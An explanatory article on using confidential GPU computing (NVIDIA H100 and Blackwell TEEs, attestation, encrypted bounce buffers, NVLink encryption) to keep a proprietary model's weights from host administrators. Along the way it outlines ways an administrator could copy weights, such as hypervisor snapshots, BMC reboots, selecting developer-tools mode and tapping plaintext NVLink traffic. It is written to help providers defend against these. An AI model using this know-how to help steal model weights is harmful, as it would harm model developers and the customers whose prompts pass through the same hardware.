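# Keeping model weights hidden from host administrators with confidential GPU computing

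## Why can a host administrator normally copy a model's weights?

Confidential GPU computing uses features in server processors and graphics processors (GPUs) that let a program work on data the machine's operator cannot read. It can protect an AI model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that the model uses to turn a prompt into an answer. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or limits, and the developer cannot retrieve the copy.

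A thief who has the weights needs little else to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists two other requirements: computing power for inference (running the trained model), which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. RAND also counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

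Developers of proprietary models mostly avoid the risk by keeping the weights on machines they control and selling access over the internet. This doesn't work for some customers, such as a hospital group that may not send patient records outside and wants the model on servers in its own building. According to NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs in most such servers, these customers have until now had to either send their data to the developer's service or run a model whose weights are public. Confidential computing lets them run a proprietary model in their own building while keeping its weights unreadable there. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies that use it this way.

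In the hospital's case, the developer is the model provider, which owns the weights and decides where anyone may decrypt them. The hospital group is the host operator, which owns and runs the servers. Its host administrators are the staff with privileged access to those servers, their management network or the room that houses them. The hospital group also owns the prompts and the answers, whereas in a public cloud the cloud company operates the host and its customer owns the data. The risk exists even if the administrators are honest, because an intruder with a stolen administrator password has the same access as the administrator.

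### The weights' path through an ordinary server

Suppose first that the hospital's servers have no confidential-computing features, or that nobody has switched them on.

The provider sends the weights as an encrypted file. Large files are usually protected with symmetric encryption, which is fast and uses one secret key to both encrypt and decrypt the data. Without that key, the file is unreadable. The server therefore needs the key too, and the provider can send it safely using public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. The provider encrypts the symmetric key with the server's public key, and can then send both the encrypted key and the encrypted weights over an untrusted network.

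The file is still encrypted on the hospital's disks, so a storage administrator who copies it gains nothing if the key is kept elsewhere. But on an ordinary server, the inference software needs the key to start the model, so the key, or a password that fetches it, is stored on the server or in a key store that the hospital's own staff run. Full-disk encryption protects a drive that someone removes from the machine. While the machine is running, though, the operating system decrypts each block as it reads it, so an administrator with root access (unrestricted rights over the operating system) can still open the files.

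Next, the inference software decrypts the weights into processor memory. Root can normally attach a debugger to any process, or read the process's memory directly and write it to a file. Many operators instead run the software in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that has its own operating system and shares the physical server with others. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and allots them memory and processor time. An ordinary hypervisor can read all of a virtual machine's memory, so an administrator who controls the hypervisor doesn't need to log in to the virtual machine. A snapshot, a routine maintenance function, can save that memory to disk.

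The weights travel from processor memory over the server's internal bus to the GPU. They stay in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory inside the GPU package, for as long as the model is in service. An ordinary GPU is a peripheral under the host's control, and the hypervisor has full access to GPU memory as well as processor memory.

An administrator can also bypass the operating system through the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that staff use to run the machine remotely. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) lists what a single BMC login gives access to: keyboard and screen, boot media over virtual USB, power, firmware updates and the host's serial console. With these, an administrator can restart the server from a disk image of their choosing. The restart clears the weights from memory, so the administrator then needs the copy on disk and the key that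 decrypts it. They can search the drives for a stored key, or alter the software that will receive the key next time.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that a BMC keeps working when the server is shut down, and that attackers can use it to manipulate data on attached storage and to disable Secure Boot, the start-up check that rejects unsigned software. iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware* quotes a US government guide as saying that BMC firmware "has access to all resources" of the server. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a GPU server, also relies on BMCs, which NVIDIA calls "a potential compromise plane".

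Copying the weights would not take long, either. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second network link can transfer in about 13 minutes. A thief might halve that time by copying a version with only four bits per weight, which RAND notes would still perform decently.

### Why the weights must be readable somewhere

A host administrator can normally copy a model's weights even when encryption in storage and on the network works as intended. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the industry had learned to secure data at rest and in motion, while data in use stayed exposed.

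The weights must be decrypted for inference because the model does arithmetic on them. Each layer of a neural network multiplies a matrix of weights *W* by a vector *x* computed from the prompt, giving *y = Wx*. Ordinary encryption leaves no usable relation between a number and its ciphertext, so multiplying the encrypted *W* by *x* produces noise. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore treats full access to the weights as a requirement of inference. Decrypting one layer at a time would still expose each layer in plaintext when it was used, and the software would need access to the key throughout.

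Homomorphic encryption is the exception because it permits arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Decrypting the result gives, at least approximately, what the same arithmetic would have given on the original numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature in 2025 for the scale and speed that AI inference needs. It has since become much faster. In *TurboFHE* (2026), You, Yang and colleagues ran BERT-Base, a small language model, under encryption in 24.6 seconds on one A100 GPU, while the developers of an earlier system had reported 602 seconds. But Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, took them 25.3 seconds on eight H100 GPUs just to process a prompt of 128 private tokens, with nearly all of the answer still to generate. Llama-3-8B is also the largest model tested in *Cachemir* (2026), a homomorphic system built for text generation, and the largest commercial models are at least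 a hundred times its size.

The main objection to this approach, more than its speed, is that it leaves the weights exposed. You et al. encrypt the customer's input, but the weights enter the calculation as plaintext constants, so a host administrator could still copy them. Encrypting the weights as well would require even more computation, because in the scheme these systems use, multiplying two ciphertexts needs an extra step, a key switch, that multiplying a ciphertext by a plain number does not. The answers would also be encrypted under a key that the host must not hold. In the simplest arrangement, the provider would have to decrypt every answer and would see the data that the hospital wanted to keep in its building.

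### Isolation, and proof of isolation

The practical alternative is to leave the weights unencrypted and restrict what can reach them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose memory the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read. Breakpoints, traces and similar debugging functions do not work inside it. Everything that handles unencrypted weights has to be inside the TEE, and NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* applies the same rule to prompts, responses and intermediate results.

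On the processor's side, the TEE in these systems is usually a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The hypervisor still starts the VM, gives it processor time and can stop it, but can no longer read the contents of its memory. The GPU needs matching protection, or the weights would be exposed when they left the processor.

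Isolation alone is not enough for a remote provider. A host administrator could start an ordinary virtual machine and call it confidential, or start a real confidential VM containing a program that decrypts the weights and writes them to a shared disk. The provider needs evidence about both the hardware and the software running on it, and that evidence relies on two standard cryptographic tools.

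A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of firmware, software or configuration, recorded at start-up, so a modified program can be detected by its different hash.

A digital signature uses a key pair in the opposite direction from encryption. The private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Attestation combines signatures with encryption. The hardware signs a statement of the machine's identity and measurements, using a key that the administrator cannot extract by ordinary means. Another party checks the statement before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

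### Hiding the weights and hiding the prompts

Much of the publicity for confidential computing is about protecting user data rather than model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent aims, so a system can pursue either or both. For example, a service might decrypt prompts on the ordinary host before passing them into the TEE, which would expose the prompts to the host but keep the weights hidden. A customer who runs a public model in a cloud TEE is protecting only the prompts, since the weights are already public.

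When the model runs in the hospital's building, the weights need protection from the hospital's administrators, and the prompts need protection from the model provider, whose software processes them inside a TEE that the hospital cannot look into. Encryption does not fully protect the prompts from the provider. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that the design offers no defence against a malicious guest image (the operating system, drivers and inference software inside the confidential VM) from the provider. The hospital therefore has to rely on controlling the network paths and logs, and perhaps on reviewing the source code. The same hardware serves both aims, but the concern here is the weights.

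NVIDIA aims to prevent anyone with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network or data centre from seeing model weights, keys or decrypted memory "through normal platform control". This aim covers every route described above, but NVIDIA explicitly excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing, power use and similar traces).

### What RAND asks of confidential computing

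RAND grades the security of model weights on five levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models so dangerous that states might try to steal them. SL5 should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, although RAND called it "nascent and not production-ready" in mid-2024.

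One of SL4's conditions is that the TEE must include protection against physical attacks, and RAND noted that GPU implementations at the time had none. This condition matters most in a customer's building, where a possible attacker can have a badge for the server room, but NVIDIA's threat model leaves it out.

RAND also wants the key that encrypts the weights to be created inside the TEE and exist nowhere else. This is stricter than the common design, in which a service outside the TEE holds the key and sends it in after attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 effectively requires a key service inside the TEE. They say such a service is hard to build when the TEE has no persistent storage.

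The last condition is that the TEE may run only signed code that auditors have examined beforehand, and that this code may output only the model's response. Confidential computing alone does not meet RAND's SL4, which requires four independent layers of security and a hardware limit on the data leaving the protected area, for example 5 percent of the weights' size per year.

SL5 keeps all of this and adds a stricter rule for storage. The weights must stay either on a completely isolated network or in a new kind of device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses cryptographic keys internally and never outputs them. RAND's device would hold the weights, and its hardware would permit only inference and limited fine-tuning, so that security would not depend on signed code alone. A tamperproof enclosure would protect it against advanced physical attacks. (RAND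 specifies "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6" for the enclosure, but that US standard has only four levels, so the number appears to be a mistake.) RAND expected all production deployments at SL5 to use such devices, including those on customers' premises, and knew of no existing implementation.

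## How does one GPU keep weights from its own host?

NVIDIA's H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with its own trusted execution environment. NVIDIA opened the feature to early users in July 2023. In confidential mode, the H100 encrypts its traffic to and from the confidential VM and blocks debugging and management access to its memory. The newer Blackwell generation keeps most of this design.

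NVIDIA's public documents explain what confidential mode does but give little detail on how the parts inside the GPU divide the work. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the missing detail in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver, intercepted calls to the OpenSSL encryption library, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their test server assigned one H100 to one confidential VM.

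### Why the GPU needs a confidential VM

Confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine (VM). With an ordinary VM, the hypervisor could read the weights in the VM's memory before they reached the GPU. It could also read the keys that protect the GPU's traffic, because the GPU's driver runs in the VM and holds a copy. A confidential VM prevents the hypervisor from reading either, but anyone who breaks into that VM also defeats the GPU's protection.

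The processor blocks every device, including the GPU, from the confidential VM's private memory. The VM can mark some memory pages as shared so that devices can reach them, but the hypervisor can reach them too. Any data traveling between the VM and the GPU must therefore pass through memory that the host can read and overwrite. The data also crosses PCIe, the server's internal bus, where someone could fit an interposer, a device that records or alters the signals between two hardware components.

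NVIDIA encrypts everything on that route with keys that only the confidential VM and the GPU hold. Before agreeing on keys, the VM needs some assurance that it is connected to a genuine H100 running NVIDIA's firmware, not an imitation built by the host administrator.

### The fused key and the boot chain

At the factory, NVIDIA gives each H100 its own elliptic-curve key pair and burns the private key into fuses, tiny links on the chip that cannot be changed back. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. A model provider has to trust that NVIDIA destroyed them, since anyone with a surviving copy could impersonate that GPU. NVIDIA also signs a certificate that ties the public key to a real NVIDIA product.

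The GPU signs attestation reports with an attestation key, which is separate from its fused key. At each full reset, it derives the attestation key pair by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, then signs a certificate for it with the fused key. The same chip with different firmware would derive a different attestation key.

The firmware runs on several small processors inside the GPU, separate from the thousands of cores that do the model's arithmetic. Gu and colleagues identified the jobs in this table and the number of encryption and signing keys each part shares with the driver.

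| Part of the GPU | Job in confidential mode | Keys shared with the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the GSP's firmware | 0 |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and negotiates keys with the driver | 6 |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, produces attestation reports, checks signed commands, erases freed memory | 6 |
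| Copy engines | Carry data in and out of protected memory, decrypting or encrypting it | 32 |

A host administrator can try to install altered firmware on any of these processors, and firmware that doesn't enforce the rules could expose the GPU's memory. Secure boot prevents this by letting each processor start only after an earlier one has checked NVIDIA's signature on its firmware. An NVIDIA reply in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* gives the order as FSP, GSP, SEC2, preceded by a separate security chip on boards that have one.

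The FSP starts by running code from read-only memory on the chip. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes it as the hardware root of trust, meaning the rest of the chain depends on it.

The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, inside the confidential VM, and is not stored on the GPU. The driver places two firmware images in unprotected memory and sends the FSP the address and signature of the smaller one, a loader. The FSP copies the loader and then verifies its signature. The loader then runs, copies the main image into GPU memory and verifies that too. The host can overwrite either image in unprotected memory, but the signature check would then fail. Because each image is copied before it is checked, the host cannot swap it after the check.

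A valid signature shows that NVIDIA wrote the firmware, but the firmware may still have bugs. An administrator could install an old version that NVIDIA signed before anyone noticed a flaw in it. NVIDIA can revoke such versions, and the attestation report includes firmware measurements, so a provider can refuse those versions.

### Switching the mode on

The person who switches on confidential mode is the host administrator, the very person it is meant to shut out. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, set out the sequence:

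1. The administrator writes the mode into a small permanent memory on the GPU card, either over PCIe or through the baseboard management controller.
2. The administrator resets the GPU, because a new mode takes effect only at a reset.
3. GPU firmware erases the GPU's memory, its internal state and any keys left from an earlier session.
4. The firmware sets up a hardware firewall around the GPU's memory, and only then enables the PCIe connection.
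5. The driver in the confidential VM negotiates keys with the GPU.
6. Software in the VM collects the GPU's certificate and attestation report, and a verifier checks them.
7. The GPU becomes available to programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform.

The hospital's administrator can safely control the switch for confidential mode as long as the provider checks the attestation report, which records the mode. If the administrator never turns confidential mode on, the provider withholds the decryption key. If the administrator turns it off after the weights are in the GPU, the change takes effect only after a reset, which erases the weights.

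The erasure also defends against a cold-boot attack, in which someone restarts a machine and quickly reads what is left in its memory. The GPU performs this erasure at every reset, whichever mode it is leaving or entering, and the host cannot access GPU memory until it is complete.

Confidential mode allows only one driver session per GPU reset. Linux normally unloads the driver's state when no program is using the GPU. In confidential mode, that would destroy the keys, and the GPU would need another reset before anyone could use it again. NVIDIA therefore requires a background program that keeps the driver's state loaded.

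### From one shared secret to 44 keys

After the reset, the driver and the GPU share no secret, and the host can see every message between them. They establish a secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange in the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating hardware devices.

In the simplest version of that exchange, the driver and the GPU share a large prime *p* and a number *g*, both public. The driver generates a random number *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*, the remainder when *g^a* is divided by *p*. The GPU generates its own random number *b* and sends *g^b* mod *p*. The driver raises the GPU's number to the power *a*, the GPU raises the driver's number to the power *b*, and both get *g^(ab)* mod *p*. The host has access to the two numbers sent but has no feasible way to recover *a* or *b* from them, so it cannot compute the result. Modern systems mostly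 use the same scheme with elliptic curves in place of powers.

If the exchange were the only protection, a hypervisor between the driver and the GPU could run a separate exchange with each, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passed between them. SPDM counters this by authenticating the GPU, which can prove its identity with keys that trace back to the key in its fuses.

Both sides derive the 44 keys in the table from the shared secret. The H100 offers eight copy engines to software, and each has four keys. The operating system's drivers and ordinary programs each get a separate pair, with one key for data entering the GPU and one for data leaving it. If a host administrator captures an encrypted block on one of these routes and injects it into another, decryption fails because the receiving end uses a different key. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the hypervisor cannot access the slots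 holding the keys, and that the keys disappear when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets.

### One block of weights on its way in

Once the hospital's confidential VM has passed its checks, received the decryption key, and decrypted the weights file into private memory, the inference software uses CUDA to copy the weights to the GPU, with the same instruction as on an ordinary server. NVIDIA's software and hardware handle the remaining steps.

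The driver first divides the data into blocks. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) counted 17,505 calls to the encryption library, each handling about 517 kilobytes, during a large copy out of a B200 Blackwell GPU. If the H100 uses blocks of that size for incoming data, filling its 80 gigabytes of memory takes roughly 155,000 blocks.

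Each block then goes through the same steps:

1. The driver encrypts the block with the copy engine's key for incoming data.
2. It writes the encrypted block to the bounce buffer, the unprotected host memory through which encrypted data passes between the confidential VM and the GPU.
3. The copy engine fetches the block from the bounce buffer over PCIe.
4. The copy engine decrypts the block, checks that nobody has altered it, and stores the result in the *compute protected region*, the large part of GPU memory that sits behind the firewall.

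Data leaving the GPU follows the same route in reverse. The hypervisor can copy the bounce buffer, and an interposer can record the bus, but both get only encrypted blocks.

NVIDIA plans to eliminate the bounce buffer on Blackwell. Newer processors and GPUs can encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, and the processor can then let an approved GPU access the confidential VM's private memory directly. Software support has been slow. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained the first parts of it in February 2026, while NVIDIA's driver still supported only bounce buffers on both generations. The B200 that Asad and Grunseid measured in June 2026 still used them.

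### Hiding the block, and catching changes and replays

The encryption method on this route is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. AES is a standard cipher that turns 16 bytes into another 16 bytes, which look random to anyone without the key. GCM uses AES to generate a long stream of such bytes and combines the stream with the data. If *P₁*, *P₂* and so on are successive 16-byte pieces of a block of weights, the encrypted pieces are

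*Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(IV, i)*

Here *K* is the key, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The copy engine generates the same stream and applies ⊕ again, which cancels the stream and leaves *Pᵢ*.

*IV* is the initialisation value, a 96-bit number that must be different for every block. If the driver encrypted two blocks *P* and *Q* with the same key and IV, the host could XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel out the stream and get *P ⊕ Q*, which shows exactly where the two blocks of weights differ. Repeating an IV also makes it possible to forge altered messages. To avoid repeats, the H100 increases the IV by one with each encryption, according to *PipeLLM* (2024).

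This encryption does not by itself prevent tampering. If the host flips one bit of the ciphertext, the same bit flips in the decrypted weight, and the model would run with an altered weight. GCM therefore also computes a short tag from the ciphertext, the key and the IV. The copy engine computes its own tag, and if the two differ, decryption fails with an error. The tag is strictly a message authentication code, because both ends hold the same secret key, although Nertney calls it a digital signature.

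A host administrator might also try a replay, saving a genuine encrypted block and sending it again later. Suppose the administrator saves block 41 with its valid tag and substitutes it for block 57. The GPU uses its own count to determine the IV, rather than taking it from the incoming message. That count has reached 57, so the GPU checks the old block against the IV for block 57 and the tag fails. The count also catches missing and reordered blocks. If block 42 never arrives, for example, block 43 fails in its place.

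The IV is 96 bits long, so Nertney puts the limit at 2⁹⁶ − 1 values per key, after which the software must change the key. At 20,000 blocks a second, reaching that limit would take more than 10¹⁷ years. Yet NVIDIA's release notes (2025) list IV exhaustion as a known issue that crashes applications in Hopper's multi-GPU mode, which cannot change keys while it runs.

This is probably because only part of the IV counts blocks. Gu and colleagues found that several channels can share one copy engine's key while each keeps its own IV. Sharing a key this way is safe only if another part of the IV identifies the channel.

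Changing keys also limits how much ciphertext an eavesdropper can collect under any one key. As of August 2025, NVIDIA did not support key changes for Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode.

### Protecting the commands

Along with the weights, the driver sends the GPU instructions about which program to run, on which data, and when to free memory. If the host could change these instructions, it might get the GPU to run a program chosen by the administrator while the decrypted weights are in GPU memory. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the feature, the confidential VM encrypts and signs command buffers and GPU programs before they cross the bus.

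Gu and colleagues traced how this works for the driver that moves memory pages between the processor and the GPU. On an ordinary server, the driver writes commands into a queue in system memory, and the GPU reads them from there. Confidential mode rules that out because the host can write to any system memory that the GPU can read. Moving the queue into protected GPU memory would solve this, but the driver can't write there directly in this mode.

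NVIDIA avoids this problem in two stages. At start-up, the driver sends SEC2 a fixed set of commands and a keyed hash, which SEC2 uses to check that nobody has altered the commands. The commands contain no secrets, so the driver doesn't encrypt them. SEC2 runs them to create 16 command channels with queues in protected memory.

For each later task, the driver encrypts the real commands and writes them to unprotected memory. One of the fixed commands already inside the GPU fetches and decrypts them, and the channel then runs them. The GPU reports completion with an encrypted signal.

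The contents of requests to the GSP, which manages the GPU, are also encrypted, using a separate pair of keys. However, the team found that queue positions and some other metadata could still be read and changed.

### What confidential mode takes away from the administrator

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read and change the GPU's memory and its control registers, the small storage locations that configure the hardware, through address ranges that every PCIe device opens to the host. Confidential mode closes the range that leads to protected memory. It also filters access to the control registers, leaving only a few visible so the host can still reset and manage the GPU.

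Gu and colleagues tested the filter by reading the H100's whole register range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. In their conference slides, they say the filter hides 99.78 percent of control registers. That figure is the share of addresses that returned zero with the mode on, and most of the range had returned error codes even with it off.

The number of locations that returned something other than zero or an error is a better guide. It still fell by more than 99 percent, from about 333,000 before the switch to 1,042 afterwards. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 locations contain. The test covered only reads, so it doesn't show which registers the host can still write to.

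Confidential mode closes three other routes:

- **Management controller:** The GPU blocks every path from the baseboard management controller to tenant data, and reduces the rest to anonymous information about the card's health.
- **JTAG:** Engineers use this debug port to examine and control a chip directly. The GPU disables it.
- **Performance counters:** These record events inside the chip, such as memory accesses, and the pattern of events can give clues about the program that is running. The GPU disables them as well.

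Closing the counters also affects people with legitimate uses for them. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling tool stopped tracing GPU programs in confidential mode, and that a standard function for timing them sometimes returned negative durations. They describe both as deliberate protection against leaks. The timing problem may not be deliberate, since NVIDIA's release notes list the function as currently unsupported but possibly available in a future version.

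The administrator still controls the power supply, resets and the GPU's mode, so they can stop the model at any time. NVIDIA's threat model excludes this kind of denial of service.

### The developer-tools mode

Developers need performance counters to find out why their software is slow. NVIDIA therefore added a third setting, CC-DevTools, alongside on and off. The driver uses the same bounce buffers and steps as in confidential mode, but the counters work.

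NVIDIA's accounts differ on how much protection this mode leaves. According to Nertney's white paper, the GPU keeps its full confidential protections except on the paths that the developer tools need. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides list the protections as off, and NVIDIA's introduction describes the mode as having "security protections disabled". A provider can refuse the mode without settling which account is right, because no customer needs it to run a finished model.

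The refusal has to be explicit because developer-tools mode is easy to miss from inside the confidential VM, where programs run just as they would with full protection. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until software in the VM sets a "GPU ready" bit, normally after attestation succeeds, but in developer-tools mode the bit is already set. A guest image that relied on the driver to block an unchecked GPU would therefore load the weights.

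The host administrator chooses the GPU's confidential-computing mode, so they could easily attack a careless provider by selecting developer-tools mode. The attestation report includes the mode, so the provider can detect this. The provider's release policy, its rules for handing over the decryption key, must require that confidential computing is on, because a rule that only rejects GPUs with it off would accept developer-tools mode.

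### The weights inside the GPU are not encrypted

After the copy engine decrypts a block, the weights are stored unencrypted in the H100's high-bandwidth memory, because Hopper GPUs do not encrypt this memory. By contrast, the CPU encrypts the confidential VM's data before sending it to the memory modules.

The GPU's HBM is left unencrypted because, according to Nertney, it is inside the GPU package, which NVIDIA considers secure against common physical tools such as interposers. An ordinary memory module plugs into a socket on the motherboard, where someone can fit an interposer between the two. The HBM chips sit next to the GPU chip under the same cover, with very fine and dense connections. Gu and colleagues note that probing these connections would mean opening the package, with a high risk of destroying the chip. Leaving the memory unencrypted also lets the GPU read it at full speed.

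The secrecy of the weights during inference therefore depends on access control. The firewall keeps out the host and any neighbouring GPUs. Once the compute cores have accessed protected memory, they can use only that memory, and any attempt to reach outside it causes a fault. Copy engines can move data out, but the hardware forces them to encrypt it. If one of these controls fails, or a bug in NVIDIA's signed firmware lets an attacker bypass them, the attacker can read the weights because they are not encrypted inside protected memory.

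Some descriptions of the technology are unclear about whether GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing keeps weights encrypted even in GPU memory, but their study measured speed, not security. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) correctly lists the H100's HBM as unprotected, but adds that the newer B100 encrypts its HBM.

NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 mention memory encryption for only one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, whose memory they describe as external to the GPU. They mention none for the B200, whose memory is inside the package, like the H100's. Unless NVIDIA states otherwise, a provider should assume that weights in a B200's memory are unencrypted, as they are in an H100's.

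### What outsiders cannot check

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver and attestation tools, but not of the firmware for the GPU's internal processors or the part of CUDA that runs inside applications. When a user asked how the copy engines and SEC2 work together in the NVIDIA forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, the company replied, "Unfortunately, we do not document these further."

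Some of the resulting gaps are harmless. Gu and colleagues could not establish whether the FSP or SEC2 switches on confidential mode and produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents. Both are inside the protected boundary, so the answer does not affect security.

A more serious gap is that the team could not assess CUDA's own route, which carries the weights. They could assess the other five routes they identified for data between the confidential VM and the GPU. They saw CUDA fetch the copy engines' keys and call OpenSSL, and inferred that it encrypts the weights as NVIDIA describes, but they recorded both the secrecy and the integrity of the route as unknown.

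Asad and Grunseid's measurement makes the inference more likely. While they copied 8.25 gibibytes out of a B200, 8.44 gibibytes passed through the encryption library, as one would expect if CUDA encrypts all bulk data. But the B200 is a newer GPU, and they measured data leaving the GPU, whereas loading weights moves data into it.

The firmware is even harder to examine from outside. A provider can use attestation to confirm that a GPU is running a version NVIDIA has approved, but has to rely on NVIDIA's account of what that version does.

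## What changes when a model needs many GPUs?

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. The H100s that NVIDIA supports in eight-GPU servers have 80 GB of memory each, so a server has 640 GB of GPU memory and the model doesn't fit. At four bits per weight, the model takes up 500 GB, which leaves 140 GB for the working data of conversations in progress.

Blackwell servers have more memory. According to Supermicro's *Secure AI*, a server built on NVIDIA's HGX B300 board has eight GPUs with 288 GB each, or 2.3 TB in total, enough to hold the trillion-weight model twice. Supermicro also sells the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs from the same Blackwell Ultra family. At 288 GB per GPU, the rack would have about 20.7 TB.

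A model that fills several GPUs also needs those GPUs to exchange data while they run it. Inference software commonly cuts each weight matrix *W* into pieces and gives every GPU one piece. With eight GPUs, the product *y = Wx* becomes

*y = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + W₈x₈*

Each GPU computes one term of the sum, and the GPUs must then exchange their terms to add them. The usual way of splitting a model needs two such exchanges per layer, so a 100-layer model makes 200 for each token it generates.

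In NVIDIA's larger servers, this traffic goes over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, and through switch chips called NVSwitches. VentureBeat puts NVLink's speed at 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU in a GB300 rack. The protections described so far cover a single GPU and its route to the processor, so NVLink needs its own protection.

### Protected PCIe on Hopper

In ordinary confidential mode, Hopper GPUs cannot split a model between them. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, each confidential VM can have only one GPU. A server can run several such VMs at once, but their GPUs cannot exchange data directly.

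According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its multi-GPU option, NVLink and the NVSwitches lie outside the trust boundary, so the GPUs would have to encrypt everything they send over them. On Hopper, the copy engines would do this encryption, as they already do for traffic to the processor. Sending every exchange through a copy engine adds delay, and for some workloads the slowdown is too large.

For multi-GPU systems, NVIDIA introduced a separate mode called Protected PCIe, which treats NVLink as trusted and sends data over it in plaintext. Traffic between the confidential VM and each GPU stays encrypted and still passes through bounce buffers. NVIDIA said it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

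The mode works only on air-cooled HGX servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches, and one confidential VM must take all twelve chips. If the host still managed the switches, an administrator might be able to redirect the plaintext traffic by changing a switch's settings. Attestation therefore covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

Protected PCIe cannot change keys while it runs, so a host administrator could collect a lot of traffic encrypted under the same keys. Changing the keys requires shutting down the confidential VM, starting it again and reloading the model. This risk is much less serious than the plaintext on NVLink, because the attacker would still have to break AES-256.

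### What a tap on NVLink would take, and what it would yield

An administrator has to open the server to read the NVLink traffic. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the data and lists the obstacles. The attacker would need a protocol analyser, which records and decodes a link's signals. Analysers for NVLink are probably harder to get than those for PCIe because NVLink is proprietary. The attacker would probably also have to alter the circuit board to connect the analyser, which might slow the link or corrupt data, and the user could notice this.

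These obstacles would stop a curious member of the hospital's IT staff, but they offer less assurance against a well-funded intelligence service, which could build an analyser or get one from a supplier. The reply is a judgement about difficulty, hedged with "I assume" and "probably", and NVIDIA offers no test to support it. Noticing a damaged link also depends on who monitors it, so if the attacker works for the host operator, the model provider needs its own record of link errors.

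How much an attacker could learn by tapping NVLink depends on how the inference software moves the weights. Some software might load the model onto one GPU and then copy pieces to the others over NVLink, where a tap would record them directly. A provider can avoid this by sending each piece over the encrypted route from the confidential VM to the GPU that will use it, so that NVLink carries only intermediate results.

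Intermediate results still give away something about the weights. Suppose an attacker knows both the inputs and the outputs of a single matrix *W* with *n* columns. They collect *n* independent inputs as the columns of a matrix *X*, and the matching outputs as the columns of *Y*. Since *Y = WX*, they can compute

*W = YX⁻¹*

and have the weights exactly, apart from rounding errors. Real traffic is less convenient. In the usual split, at least two matrices and a nonlinear step lie between one exchange and the next, so the attacker cannot solve for either matrix this way. They could still work out the inputs and outputs of each small section of the model, which is much more to work from than its finished answers. The same data would reveal a good deal about the hospital's prompts.

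A provider that finds this unacceptable can refuse Protected PCIe in its release policy. NVIDIA supplies a separate verifier program for the mode, so a provider is unlikely to accept it by accident.

### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell removes the trade-off by building encryption hardware into NVLink. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, the hardware runs at or near the link's full speed. Data no longer has to go through a copy engine, and a tap on the circuit board would record only ciphertext.

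The software arrived later than the hardware. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode in which one confidential VM could use up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink, but that month's release notes listed support for only one B200 per VM. A user in the forum thread who tried eight found that NVLink did not appear, and was told that it would work in a coming release. The user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were running with NVLink encryption on driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, the compatibility list for running containers (packaged programs) inside confidential VMs, now includes the B200 for multi-GPU use.

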